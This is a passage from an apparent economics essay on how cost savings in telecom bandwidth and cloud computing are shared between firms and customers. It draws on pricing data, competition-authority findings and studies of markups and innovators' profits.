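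## Telecom bandwidth: cheap long-distance capacity and expensive last miles

Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection can carry data, usually measured in megabits per second (Mbps). It is sold in two markets. Networks buy long-distance capacity from one another in data centres where dozens of carriers compete. Households and phone users buy the last link, from a company's nearest cabinet or mast to their device, and have only a few companies to choose from. The wholesale price per Mbps has fallen by more than 99.9% since the late 1990s. Retail bills have fallen far less, but customers now get much more data for them, and economists disagree about how large a price cut the extra data amounts to.

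### The wholesale price

The standard wholesale product is IP transit. For a monthly fee per Mbps, a carrier delivers a customer's traffic to and from every other network on the internet. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* puts the American price at roughly $1,200 per Mbps in 1998 and shows it falling every year after that. The exact prices are disputable because services differ and contracts are often confidential. According to Norton's *Current street prices for US Internet Transit* (2004), a network that committed to 1 Mbps in 2004 paid about $125, while one that committed to 1,000 Mbps paid $30 per Mbps.

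The later figures in the table come from the research firm TeleGeography. Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply* reports the 2008 and 2013 figures, ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015) reports the 2015 figure, and Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) reports the latest.

| Year | Market and size of connection | Monthly price per Mbps |
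|---|---|---|
| 2004 | United States, 1,000 Mbps | $30 |
| 2008 | London, 1,000 Mbps | $13 |
| About 2013 | London, 10,000 Mbps | $1.50 |
| 2015 | London, 10,000 Mbps | $1.00 |
| 2026 | Main American and European cities, 400,000 Mbps | $0.08 |

From 2004 to 2026 the price fell by an average of 24% a year. Part of that decline is a bulk discount, since buyers moved to larger connections. Boudreau finds that the price of a 100,000 Mbps connection fell 17% a year across major cities between 2023 and 2026. The lowest offers have stopped falling and are now $0.03, and more carriers are bidding close to that.

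Carriers have little room to keep cost savings as profit because one carrier's transit is much like another's. Large buyers can also exchange traffic directly with other networks, often without payment, and the biggest have built their own cables. Google, Meta and other content and cloud companies now dominate international capacity, according to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2026* (2026).

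Prices fall later where competition arrives later. Three years ago, the price of IP transit in Mumbai was 9.2 times Singapore's. It has since fallen 35% a year to $0.97, which is 3.7 times Singapore's. In Seoul, where government rules set the terms on which networks connect to each other, TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* reports that the price fell only 4% a year, to $0.82.

### Who paid for the glut

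Investors paid for part of the early fall in prices. In the late 1990s, carriers raised money to lay optical fibre in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every three months. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) calculates that the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand multiplied the capacity of each strand by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold.

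Network builders spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre, most of which lay unused in 2002, according to NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean*. Bandwidth prices fell by about 65% a year for two years, or 88% in total. Global Crossing, whose network linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries, had never made a profit when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.5 billion, Knowledge at Wharton reports. A Singaporean state-owned company later rescued it for $250 million. The carrier 360networks had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million, according to Caslon, an Australian research firm.

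Such sales let a cable's new owner profit at prices that had ruined its builder. Investors who want a 10% annual return on $850 million need $85 million a year from the cable, while a buyer who paid $18 million needs only $1.8 million. Solar makers' shareholders are funding a similar discount today, but the discount on fibre lasted much longer because the cables last for decades. Odlyzko advised treating the surplus long-distance fibre as free.

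The bust cannot explain why the price kept falling for another two decades. Boudreau attributes the recent price cuts in hubs such as London and New York mainly to new transmission technology, which lowers the cost of each Mbps. Wholesale buyers thus benefited once at the expense of bankrupt investors, and then from a long run of ordinary cost savings.

Even during the glut, fibre to homes and businesses was scarce, as Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?* noted in 2002.

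### Why the last link is different

If a household uses an average of 3 Mbps in the busiest hour of the evening, its provider pays 24 cents a month for that transit at $0.08 per Mbps. At the 1998 price, the provider would have paid $3,600 a month. Halving the transit price again would save only 12 cents a month.

Most of the bill pays for the line, the equipment and the staff. Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020) report in *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output* that installation makes up most of the cost of a fibre network and has changed little in recent decades. Over the same decades, the data rate of widely installed fibre systems rose about a millionfold. Millions of users share the cost of installing a cable under the Atlantic and benefit from every improvement in its speed, while the trench to a single house serves only one customer.

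A second company that digs up the same street has to split the customers with the first, so few streets have many networks. Governments limit the number of mobile networks through the spectrum licences they issue, which makes mobile a good place to measure how much the number of owners matters.

Until 2012, Orange, SFR and Bouygues owned all of France's mobile networks. Free Mobile opened a fourth that January, with very cheap plans. *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion* (Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, 2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) uses data on the plans of about 6,000 customers from late 2011 to the end of 2014 to estimate how customers weigh price, data allowance, coverage and brand. It then removes Free Mobile from the model to estimate what customers would have lost without it.

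Free's customers paid an average of €11.53 a month, compared with €26–32 at the older companies' main brands. Those companies responded with cheap brands of their own, at about €16. By the end of 2014, Free had about 20% of the market and their cheap brands had 14%.

Customers gained about €4.6 billion over three years, or 7.7% of industry sales. Free's own plans accounted for 51% of the gain, the rivals' cheap brands for 31%, and price changes on existing plans for 18%. The net gain to customers and companies combined was €2.2 billion, so the companies must have lost about €2.4 billion of profit, before counting the fixed costs of the new network and brands.

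The rivals could have launched cheap brands years earlier. In the model, launching one alone before Free arrived would have raised Orange's profit by €429 million, before deducting the brand's fixed costs. After Free arrived, going without the brand would have reduced Orange's profit by €354 million. If Orange had made both decisions independently, the fixed costs would have to be above €429 million to explain why it first held back and below €354 million to explain why it later launched, which is impossible. The same contradiction holds for the other two companies. Bourreau and colleagues conclude that the three had tacitly agreed to stay out of the cheap segment. They stress that the evidence is indirect, although the competition authority had fined the same companies €534 million in 2005 for sharing information and coordinating their market shares.

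French customers paid 17% more than Americans for mobile service in 2011 and 27% less in 2014, according to AEA's *Fighting brands and mobile phone plans* (2022). That is a fall of about 38% relative to American prices. The cost of supplying mobile service did not fall that much over the same period, so most of the room for lower prices must have existed before Free entered the market.

*Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2017) compares price changes in countries that gained or lost a mobile operator with price changes over the same period in countries that did not. It uses the tariffs of the two largest operators in each of 33 countries, mostly for 2006–2014, to calculate the cheapest bill for light, medium and heavy users.

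A merger that turns four equal operators into three raises bills by an estimated 16.3%, or €81 a year for the medium user, whose annual bill averaged €498. Investment per operator rises by 19.3%, which implies that total investment falls by about a tenth because there is one fewer operator. However, the direct estimate of total investment was too imprecise to distinguish a fall from no change.

Governments can also increase competition without adding a network, by adopting rules that make it easier for customers to switch operators. *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* (Faccio and Zingales, 2018) compares 148 countries using a score for how far their telecom rules promote competition. Number portability, one of these rules, lets customers keep their number when they switch. It was associated with monthly prices about $10 lower for a plan with one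 gigabyte of data, and with operating margins (before depreciation) 4 percentage points lower. Countries that adopt such rules may differ in other ways that lower prices, so changes within a country are stronger evidence. Israel's score rose from 17.5 to 52 out of 88 between 2010 and 2012, and revenue per user fell by a third.

The United States has similar rules to Denmark and Germany but, in Faccio and Zingales' view, weaker antitrust enforcement. Its operators took in $67.60 a month per subscriber, against $31.01 in Denmark and $23.28 in Germany. Americans would have saved $44 billion a year at Danish prices and $65 billion at German prices. American networks were also better, so part of the difference paid for quality. The abstract of the 2022 published version, also titled *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, has no dollar estimate but reports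 that operators with more politicians on their boards tend to face rules that do less to promote competition.

### The case for the operators

Operators reply that customers got the saving as a better product. Free's €19.99 plan came with 3 GB of data a month when it launched in 2012, and with 350 GB at the same price in 2025. In the United States, the *2026 Broadband Pricing Index (BPI)* (2026) from the trade association USTelecom shows that download speeds on the most popular home plans have risen 145% since 2014. Nominal prices were flat last year. The real price of plans between 100 and 249 Mbps fell 17.2%, and that of gigabit plans fell 4.9%.

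The other argument is that a network needs margins to pay for its next upgrade. Mobile companies have replaced their radio equipment about once a decade, and Genakos and colleagues' figure for investment per operator supports the idea that larger operators spend more. *A review of the empirical evidence on the effects of market concentration* found that investment was highest in countries with three networks, though not significantly higher than in countries with four, and called the evidence on prices "conclusively inconclusive". *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint* concludes that the data on the 2020 merger, which cut the number of national networks in the US from four to three, are consistent with a gain for consumers.

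Others are more critical of that merger because T-Mobile and Sprint had competed hardest for low-income customers. In Microeconomic Insights' *Fighting brands, competition, and consumers*, Bourreau and colleagues suggest that an aggressive challenger may compete less aggressively once a merger has made it large. The argument that high margins fund better networks also implies that countries with tougher competition rules should have worse ones, but Faccio and Zingales found no sign of lower quality or investment in those countries.

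### How far did retail prices fall?

The operators' first argument depends on how data is counted. British statisticians found that estimates of the change in telecom prices range from a small rise to an almost total fall. Between 2010 and 2017, UK data use rose to about 24 times its starting level, while the official price index for telecom services rose 3%. *Telecoms Deflators* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2022) calculates five alternative indices from the regulator's data.

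| Method | Price change, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|
| Official index | +3% |
| Broadband and mobile data added, weights updated yearly | −51% |
| Line rental shared between calls and data by revenue | −64% |
| Line rental shared by volume of data (preferred) | −73% |
| Mobile bundles also shared by volume | −85% |
| Total revenue divided by total data | −96% |

The last method treats every service as the transport of data, counting a minute of speech as 480 kilobytes and a text message as 140 bytes. Data volume rose 24-fold while industry revenue hardly changed, which implies a price cut of about 96%. The method's weakness is that a byte is worth more in some uses than in others. People paid a penny each for text messages, or about £71,000 per gigabyte.

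The methods in between differ in how much weight they give to data, whose price fell fastest. Line rental made up 40–44% of fixed-line revenue. Customers never buy it separately, so Abdirahman and colleagues divided that revenue between calls and broadband. They did not divide mobile bundles by volume. Doing so would imply that the industry earned £60,000 from texts inside bundles in 2017, when texts outside bundles brought in £642 million.

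Britain has since adopted one of the new indexes, which added about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured economic growth, according to ESCoE's *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics* (2026). Methods also differ widely between countries. Canada's official telecom index rose by almost 30% between 2002 and 2015, while those of several European countries fell, although they all used much the same technology.

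The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about pass-through. Suppose an operator charges each customer £20 a month and spends £13 on each, and both figures stay the same while data use per customer rises from 1 GB to 24 GB.

- Per gigabyte, the price falls from £20 to 83p and the cost from £13 to 54p, a pass-through rate of about 1.5.
- Per customer, nothing has changed, so there is no saving to pass on.
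- Dividing the change in the bill by the change in the cost per gigabyte gives a rate of 0, as if the operator had kept everything. Its profit is still £7.

Critics who compare flat bills with the falling cost of carrying data are making the third calculation. Margins are a safer guide because they do not depend on the choice of unit. Genakos and colleagues found that the price of a typical basket of mobile use fell by almost half between 2006 and 2014, while operators' margins before depreciation stayed fairly stable at about 35% of revenue. Operators as a group therefore did not turn falling costs into wider margins. But steady margins can still be too high, and the French and merger studies suggest that they often are in markets with only three networks.

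### Prices and networks now

Most American homes can choose between a cable company and a phone company for a wired line, and mobile networks now sell home internet too. Plans of 100 Mbps to about 1,000 Mbps list for less than $90 a month on average, and 2,000 Mbps plans for $179, according to Telecompetitor's *2025 average price for internet increases due to new multi-gig offerings*. The number of plans this fast doubled in 2025, which raised the average price of all plans by $7, or nearly 5%. The Free State Foundation (2026) acknowledges that the cheapest plans are becoming rarer, but notes that some providers offer discounts to poor households, such as a 75 Mbps plan at $14.95.

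The three national networks charge roughly $60 to $100 a month for an unlimited mobile line, while resellers that rent access to the same networks charge as little as $25. The government had arranged for the satellite company EchoStar to replace Sprint as the fourth network, but in 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T.

Canada went the other way. Rogers, Bell and Telus have most of its mobile customers. When Rogers bought the cable company Shaw in 2023, the government approved the deal only after Shaw's mobile business, Freedom, was sold to Quebecor, a regional operator with a reason to undercut the big three. In the year to February 2024, the official index of mobile prices fell by more than a quarter. Plans with 50 GB or more now sell for about C$35–50 a month.

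In Europe, regulators generally make the former phone monopolies rent their lines to competitors, and a fast fibre line in France costs about €30–50 a month. Most countries have three or four mobile networks, and the number is shrinking. Britain went from four to three in 2025, when Vodafone and Three merged. That October, Orange, Bouygues and Free's owner offered €17 billion for most of SFR, whose owner rejected the bid. Such a sale would take France back to three networks. If bills then rose by the average increase that Genakos and colleagues found, Free's €19.99 plan would cost about €3 more a month.

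## Cloud computing: price cuts, switching costs and lasting margins

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software tools over the internet, so a company can run its website or payroll without owning a server. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the first of the large providers, opened in 2006. Its prices for a given quality of service fell steadily, then faster after Microsoft and Google became serious rivals. But unlike the makers of solar modules and television panels, AWS has kept wide margins throughout, and it now earns about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales. One reason is that moving to another provider is expensive, so few customers leave.

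### What a provider sells

The basic product is a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Providers rent out virtual machines by the hour and storage by the terabyte per month. They also run databases for customers and sell "serverless" services, for which the customer supplies only program code and pays only while it runs. The more work a provider takes over, the less its service tends to resemble a competitor's.

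Unit costs fell partly because processors got cheaper for a given speed and partly because customers shared servers. A company's own server may be busy only 10% of the time. If a provider divides the same server among many customers and keeps it busy 40% of the time, the hardware cost of each useful hour drops by three quarters. The number of virtual machines per server in the United States grew by nearly 12% a year from 2007 to 2013 (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021, *The Rise of Cloud Computing*). Large providers also spread the cost of data centres over more customers, and some build their own servers from purchased parts.

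### Faster price cuts once rivals arrived

Byrne and colleagues used the Internet Archive to collect the prices AWS posted on its website between 2009 and 2016. For virtual machines and databases, they adjusted prices for features such as processor power and memory, using the hedonic method that two of them had applied to microprocessors. Storage prices needed no such adjustment because a terabyte is the same product every year.

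| Average change in AWS's price per year | Up to the end of 2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | −5.1% | −10.5% |
| Databases | −3.3% | −22.6% |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% |

Microsoft began posting its cloud prices in early 2014, and Google followed later that year. In the first quarter of 2014, AWS's price for a virtual machine of given quality fell 28%, and its price for a customer's first terabyte of storage fell 65%. Database prices fell 41% in the next quarter. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was responding to its new rivals. The timing is consistent with this, but AWS replaced most of its virtual machine types with better ones in the same months, so new hardware may explain part of the drop. AWS cut prices again, by 13–26%, in early 2016.

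The 10.5% figure may be too low. The index for virtual machines fell from 78 to 49 between the end of 2013 and the end of 2016, or 14.5% a year.

Before 2014, AWS probably kept a good part of its savings. The price of its virtual machines fell 5% a year, while microprocessor prices fell 42% a year by the estimate described earlier. That gap is very wide, but it doesn't measure how much AWS kept, because processors are only one of a data centre's costs.

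The index uses list prices, but heavy users pay less. Customers who moved to discounted plans saw prices fall faster than the table shows, at least while they were moving. The index also covers only basic services, which are the most similar across providers, and leaves out more specialised ones, where a provider has more freedom to set its price.

### Margins that outlasted the price cuts

AWS's operating margin was between 25% and 30% in every year from 2017 to 2023 and rose to 37% in 2024, according to *Appendix E*, on profitability, of the cloud investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google's cloud business lost 74 cents for each dollar of sales in 2018. It made its first annual profit in 2023 and had a margin of 14% in 2024. A small part of the improvement came from accounting, because Google lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six,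 which lowers depreciation. Restating its 2022 results on that basis raised that year's margin from −11% to −7%.

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made an operating profit of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Its operating margin was 38.6%, up from 34.6% a year earlier. Sales grew by $13 billion and profit by $6.3 billion, so about half of the extra revenue was profit.

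AWS's margin does not yet reflect the full cost of Amazon's investment in AI. Amazon's spending on property and equipment, mainly for AI, rose by $94.8 billion in a year, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Depreciation spreads that spending over several years, so AWS's margin could narrow if AI demand disappoints.

### How switching costs protect a margin

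A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or risk by changing supplier. Suppose a company pays its provider $100,000 a month and moving would cost $400,000: $25,000 in fees to transfer its data out, $300,000 to rewrite software, and $75,000 to retrain staff and run both systems for a while. If the company plans two years ahead, a rival has to cut its $2.4 million bill by more than $400,000, or 16.7%, to make moving worthwhile. The current provider can therefore charge up to $400,000 more than its rival over those two years and still keep the customer.

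If both providers halve their prices and the company's usage stays the same, its bill falls to $50,000 a month, but rewriting the software costs as much as before. The rival must now be 33% cheaper to win the customer. Falling prices can leave a provider more room for a high margin, because switching costs are mostly engineers' time, which does not get cheaper along with the servers. Growing usage has the opposite effect, because it raises the bill and makes switching more worthwhile.

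Cloud providers charge "egress fees" when customers transfer data to another cloud. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) found that these fees weigh most on smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending. The fees also discourage companies from using two clouds at once, since data then has to move between them repeatedly.

Each provider's proprietary databases and tools have their own features and interfaces, so software written for one provider may need rewriting for another, and staff who know one system have to learn the other. In the example, this rewriting and retraining make up most of the cost of leaving.

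**Committed-spend discounts.** Suppose a customer uses services with a list price of $1.2 million a year and gets 10% off for promising to spend at least $1 million. If it moves a third of its work to a rival, its spending falls below the threshold and it loses the $80,000 discount on the work that stays. To keep the customer's total bill the same, the rival has to charge $280,000 for the moved work, 30% below the first provider's list price of $400,000.

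The CMA nevertheless found that these agreements do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can match them and still make a profit. That is plausible when margins are as wide as AWS's.

**Software licences.** Many companies depend on Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on a competitor's. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for these programs than it charges its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers also cannot move their existing licences to AWS or Google. Licences affect cloud prices, and in Byrne and colleagues' data a virtual machine running the free Linux system typically cost about 29% less than the same machine running Windows. Microsoft can keep customers on Azure by raising its competitors' costs, without cutting Azure's prices.

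### What the CMA measured

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ran from October 2023 to 31 July 2025. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic infrastructure, and Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. That figure alone is weak evidence of high switching costs, because satisfied customers also stay, but many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

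The CMA then tested whether the two leaders earned more than investors needed. It divided each cloud business's operating profit by its capital employed, meaning the data centres, servers and other assets in use, less what the business owed to suppliers and to customers who had paid in advance. It compared this return with the cost of capital, estimated as

cost of capital = (risk-free rate + β × extra return on shares) adjusted for inflation and tax

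where β measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the whole market. At the low end, a risk-free rate of 0.2%, a β of 1 and an extra return of 6% give 6.2%. Inflation of 2% raises that to 8.3%, and dividing by 0.85 to allow for a 15% tax rate gives 9.8%. The high end came to 13.9%, so the CMA used a range of 10–14%.

AWS's return has been above that range since 2015 and above 20% since 2016. Azure's was above 20% in each of the three financial years to 2024, although the CMA had to estimate it because Microsoft does not calculate an operating profit for Azure. Even when the CMA counted all of AWS's assets and deducted nothing, which it considered too harsh a test, the return in 2024 was 26%. If its investors required 14%, AWS could have given up almost half of its profit that year and still met that requirement. At a margin of 37%, that is about 17% of revenue, so AWS could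 have charged roughly a sixth less for the same services.

AWS argued that its capital should include goodwill and brand value, which would lower its measured return. The CMA replied that AWS had not shown what it spent to create these assets. Goodwill can also be a price paid for expected future profits, and counting it as capital would make any excess profit look normal.

Microsoft objected that the calculation left out the early cost of building Azure, because equipment bought long ago had dropped off its books. This is a stronger argument, since a successful business must recover its early losses before any of its income is rent. The CMA answered that the old equipment had also earned income in years the calculation didn't cover. Microsoft's point matters less for AWS, whose returns have been high for about a decade.

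Losses elsewhere in the industry do not change the result much either. Google's cloud business lost about $12 billion from 2020 to 2022, as originally reported, while AWS made $56 billion.

Microsoft (2025) told the CMA that its provisional report had relied on the wrong evidence and that competition was working for customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, responding to the provisional decision, argued that high profits do not prove a lack of competition and that a snapshot misses how quickly the industry innovates. The CMA's own findings partly support both responses. Customers praised the providers' quality and innovation, and AWS's share of the infrastructure market has fallen since 2020. But Microsoft gained share over the same period, and if switching were easy, cheaper rivals should have won customers during a decade of excess returns.

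### Remedies in Britain and the European Union

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the regulator set rules for how a firm treats its customers and rivals. The group imposed no remedies itself. It had provisionally decided against direct orders on egress fees, technical barriers and licensing, according to the CMA's *Appendix W*.

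In 2026 the CMA held off from a designation investigation into cloud services, and in return Amazon and Microsoft agreed to act on egress fees and on making their services work with competitors', according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. The CMA says in *Actions on cloud and business software* that it can return to formal measures if it needs to. In October it found that both companies had reduced their switching fees but should do more, as Stanciuc reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (2026).

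The CMA went further on licensing. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Adshead (2026) reports in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that 25 organisations supported a designation in their responses to the CMA. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, put the cost to the British public sector at £60 million a year. This estimate deserves some caution because Google would gain from a change in the licences.

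Since January 2024, the European Union's Data Act has limited what cloud providers may charge departing customers to their cost of the move. From 12 January 2027, it bans switching charges, including egress fees, although providers may still recover the cost of transfers when a customer uses two clouds at the same time.

For the company in the example, the ban would remove $25,000 of the $400,000 cost of moving, so a rival would still have to be 15.6% cheaper, down from 16.7%. A business that mainly stores data would benefit much more. The Act also requires providers to remove technical obstacles to switching, and this requirement could matter more than the ban on fees if regulators enforce it.

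### Who received the savings

Business customers received the first share of the savings. By Byrne and colleagues' index, a virtual machine that cost $100 in early 2009 cost $49 by the end of 2016, and storage that cost $100 fell to roughly $23. Customers who moved from their own servers may have saved more, since they also stopped paying for idle machines.

There is little direct evidence on how much of their savings cloud users passed on to their own customers, but theory gives some reason for optimism. AWS's list prices are open to everyone, so a price cut lowers costs for a whole industry, and competing firms pass on most of a saving they share. Renting by the hour also replaces the fixed cost of buying servers with a cost that grows with use, so a new online business can start with a small bill. Easier entry tends to push prices down.

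But the effect on any one price is too small to see. If a retailer spends 2% of its revenue on cloud services and the price of those services halves, passing on the whole saving lowers its prices by 1%. Households may also receive the benefit as a better app or a free service, which price statistics largely miss.

The cost of weak competition is just as hard to notice. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. If businesses passed all of that on to consumers, it would come to about £7 per person a year.

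## How much innovators keep across the whole economy

Results varied widely across the five industries: panel makers failed to recover the cost of their factories, while AWS earned wide margins for a decade. To find the typical result, economists have compared profits with productivity growth across the US economy, and their estimates suggest that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations. Studies of markups at individual firms, some of which show a steep rise since 1980, suggest that the share may now be larger.

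### The 2.2% estimate

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Social value means everything that better production methods add, whoever receives it. The innovators' part is their profit above the normal return on capital, which Nordhaus named Schumpeterian profit after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

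The estimate depends on the fraction of a new saving that the innovator keeps at first, α, and the fraction of the resulting profit that competition removes each year, λ. If productivity grows at a rate h, excess profit settles at the level where new gains replace the lost ones:

excess profit as a share of sales = α · h / λ

Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gains from their innovations (α), and that the resulting excess profit shrinks by about 20% a year (λ). With productivity growth of 1.5% a year, firms would add excess profit worth 0.105% of sales each year and lose a fifth of what they already had, so the total would settle at about 0.5% of sales.

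Nordhaus inferred α from profits and productivity. Productivity had grown steadily, but after subtracting a normal return, he found excess profits of only 0.19% a year on the replacement cost of business capital. Innovators must therefore have kept only a small share of each saving or quickly lost the share they kept.

The last step adds up the whole life of an innovation. A saving of $1 a year that lasts for ever is worth 1/r today, where r is the discount rate minus the growth rate. The innovator's part starts at α and shrinks by λ a year, so it is worth α/(r + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives

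share kept = α · r / (r + λ)

This is a simplified version of the reasoning, but with r at 9% it gives 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2%.

The 20% value for λ is partly a judgement, but the result does not depend much on it. If competition removed only 10% of the profit each year, α would have to be 3.5% to produce the same excess profit, and innovators would keep 1.7%. At 40% a year, α would have to be 14%, and they would keep 2.6%.

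The assumed normal return affects the estimate far more. If investors had required 1 percentage point less than Nordhaus assumed, excess profit would have been 1.19% of capital instead of 0.19%, and the innovators' share would have been about 14%. Nobody can measure the required return over half a century to within a percentage point, so the evidence supports a small share much better than it supports the specific figure of 2.2%.

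The estimate is a poor guide to any single case. It pools winners and losers, which is right for judging whether innovation pays overall but hides the firms that did very well. It also attributes all productivity growth to innovators, including the part that came from public research or foreign ideas that no American firm could have owned. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction, but each of these estimates still pools thousands of markets.

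α and λ can be very different in a concentrated market. If a firm initially keeps half of a saving, as a monopolist facing a straight demand line does on each unit, and competition removes only 2% of the profit a year, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.09/0.11, or 41%. An average over 53 years also cannot describe a single decade, in which a shortage or a new monopoly may dominate.

### The dispute over rising markups

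De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated the markups of publicly traded American firms from 1955 to 2016. Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so they used a formula that follows from the assumption that firms produce at the lowest possible cost:

markup = θ · (sales / spending on variable inputs)

Here θ is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more variable inputs, such as materials and production labour. If θ is 0.85, a firm that spends 70% of its revenue on those inputs has a markup of about 1.21, and one that spends 53% has a markup of about 1.60.

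They found that the average markup was stable until 1980 and then rose from 1.21 to 1.61. The median firm's markup did not change. Markups rose among the firms with the highest markups, and sales moved towards firms whose markups were already high. The average profit rate, after all costs including capital, rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. Overhead costs also rose, from 15% to 21% of total cost, but not enough to explain the higher markups.

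Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, could not reproduce this result from the data the article describes. The article's code dropped 27% of the observations, mostly because firms had not reported overhead costs separately. With those firms restored and finance and insurance excluded, the average markup rose from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to only about 1.35 in 2016.

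Finance had to be treated separately because the database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually does not count the interest it pays as a cost of goods sold. By this measure, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016.

De Loecker and co-authors replied that unusual pharmaceutical firms had distorted the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry, and the result hardly changed. Their critique still leaves open whether the restored firms' markups are understated, because a firm that does not list overhead separately may include some of it in the cost of goods sold. The restored firms did report higher costs of goods and lower sales than others. But dropping them removes companies such as Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS from an estimate meant to describe the whole economy.

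Both sides agree that sales have moved towards firms with high markups, but De Loecker and co-authors found that markups rose within firms, while Benkard and colleagues found that they fell. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude that markups and profit rates have risen in the United States and worldwide.

Economists also disagree about the cause. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed studies that follow single industries over long periods and concluded that they showed technology mattered a great deal and did not point to weak antitrust enforcement. Baker and Scott Morton reject that reading, arguing that several methods with different weaknesses all show market power growing for decades.

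### Cheaper groceries to make, but not to buy

A markup can rise because prices went up or because costs fell and prices did not follow. Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, separated these two causes for 133 categories of American consumer goods, such as cereal, shampoo and cold medicine, from 2006 to 2019. They used shop-scanner records of prices and quantities, and a separate panel of households' purchases, to estimate how buyers in each category and year responded to price. They then calculated the marginal cost at which each observed price would be the most profitable.

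Markups on the same products rose by about 30%. The average markup as a share of the price went from about 0.45 to 0.60, so price divided by marginal cost went from 1.8 to 2.5. Unlike in the company data, sales did not shift towards high-markup products. Marginal costs fell by about 30% after inflation, while prices ended 2% higher.

After adjusting for inflation, a product that sold for $1.00 in 2006 and cost 55 cents to make would have cost about 39 cents and sold for $1.02 by 2019. The makers and shops together would have kept the whole 16-cent saving and 2 cents more. Without adjusting for inflation, marginal costs barely changed over the 13 years, while prices rose roughly in line with inflation elsewhere in the economy.

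Competition would normally have pushed prices down. Döpper and colleagues explain the difference by buyers becoming about 30% less responsive to price. A simulation that changed only marginal costs and price sensitivity produced nearly the same rise in markups as the full model. Coupon use fell by half over the period, and the time Americans spent shopping for such goods fell by about 20%, which suggests people had become less willing to spend time looking for lower prices. Changes in where people shop and in firms' spending on marketing or research did not explain the shift.

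The two explanations are linked because the model infers cost from price sensitivity, as most studies of market power do. At a price of $1.00, an elasticity of 2.2 implies a cost of 55 cents, and an elasticity of 1.7 implies about 41 cents. An error that makes buyers look less sensitive therefore also makes costs look lower. Hidden price-fixing would also distort the estimates. Some evidence from outside the model supports the finding that costs fell. Procter & Gamble expected a savings plan begun in 2012 to cut its annual costs by $3.6 billion in 2019, and the estimated cost of coffee moved one-for-one with the world price of coffee beans.

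Consumer surplus per person from these products still rose over the period, with more of the gain going to richer households, but it would have been 18% higher in 2019 if markups had returned to their 2006 levels. By contrast, Döpper and colleagues cite a study of American car makers whose markups fell between 1980 and 2018, while their marginal costs fell by 1.4% a year for a car with the same features.

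### What happens to prices when factories automate

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) uses records of French manufacturing firms and plants from 1995 to 2017 to examine how particular cost-saving investments affect a firm's prices. Productivity statistics and markups don't show this effect.

Firms often invest because demand is growing, which would raise their sales even if the machines had no effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied French firms that buy machines from particular foreign suppliers. When a supplier improved its machines or lowered their price, it gained market share in other European countries, and its existing French customers automated more. Comparing those customers with firms tied to less successful suppliers isolates the effect of cheaper automation, provided that the two groups would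 otherwise have grown alike. The firms' earlier results gave no sign that this assumption was wrong.

Firms that automated 10% more had about 3.7% higher sales and 3.7% more employees. Their profits rose, while wages did not change measurably. Employment fell at competing firms. Industry-wide sales and jobs grew only where French firms faced strong import competition, so much of the extra business probably came from foreign rivals.

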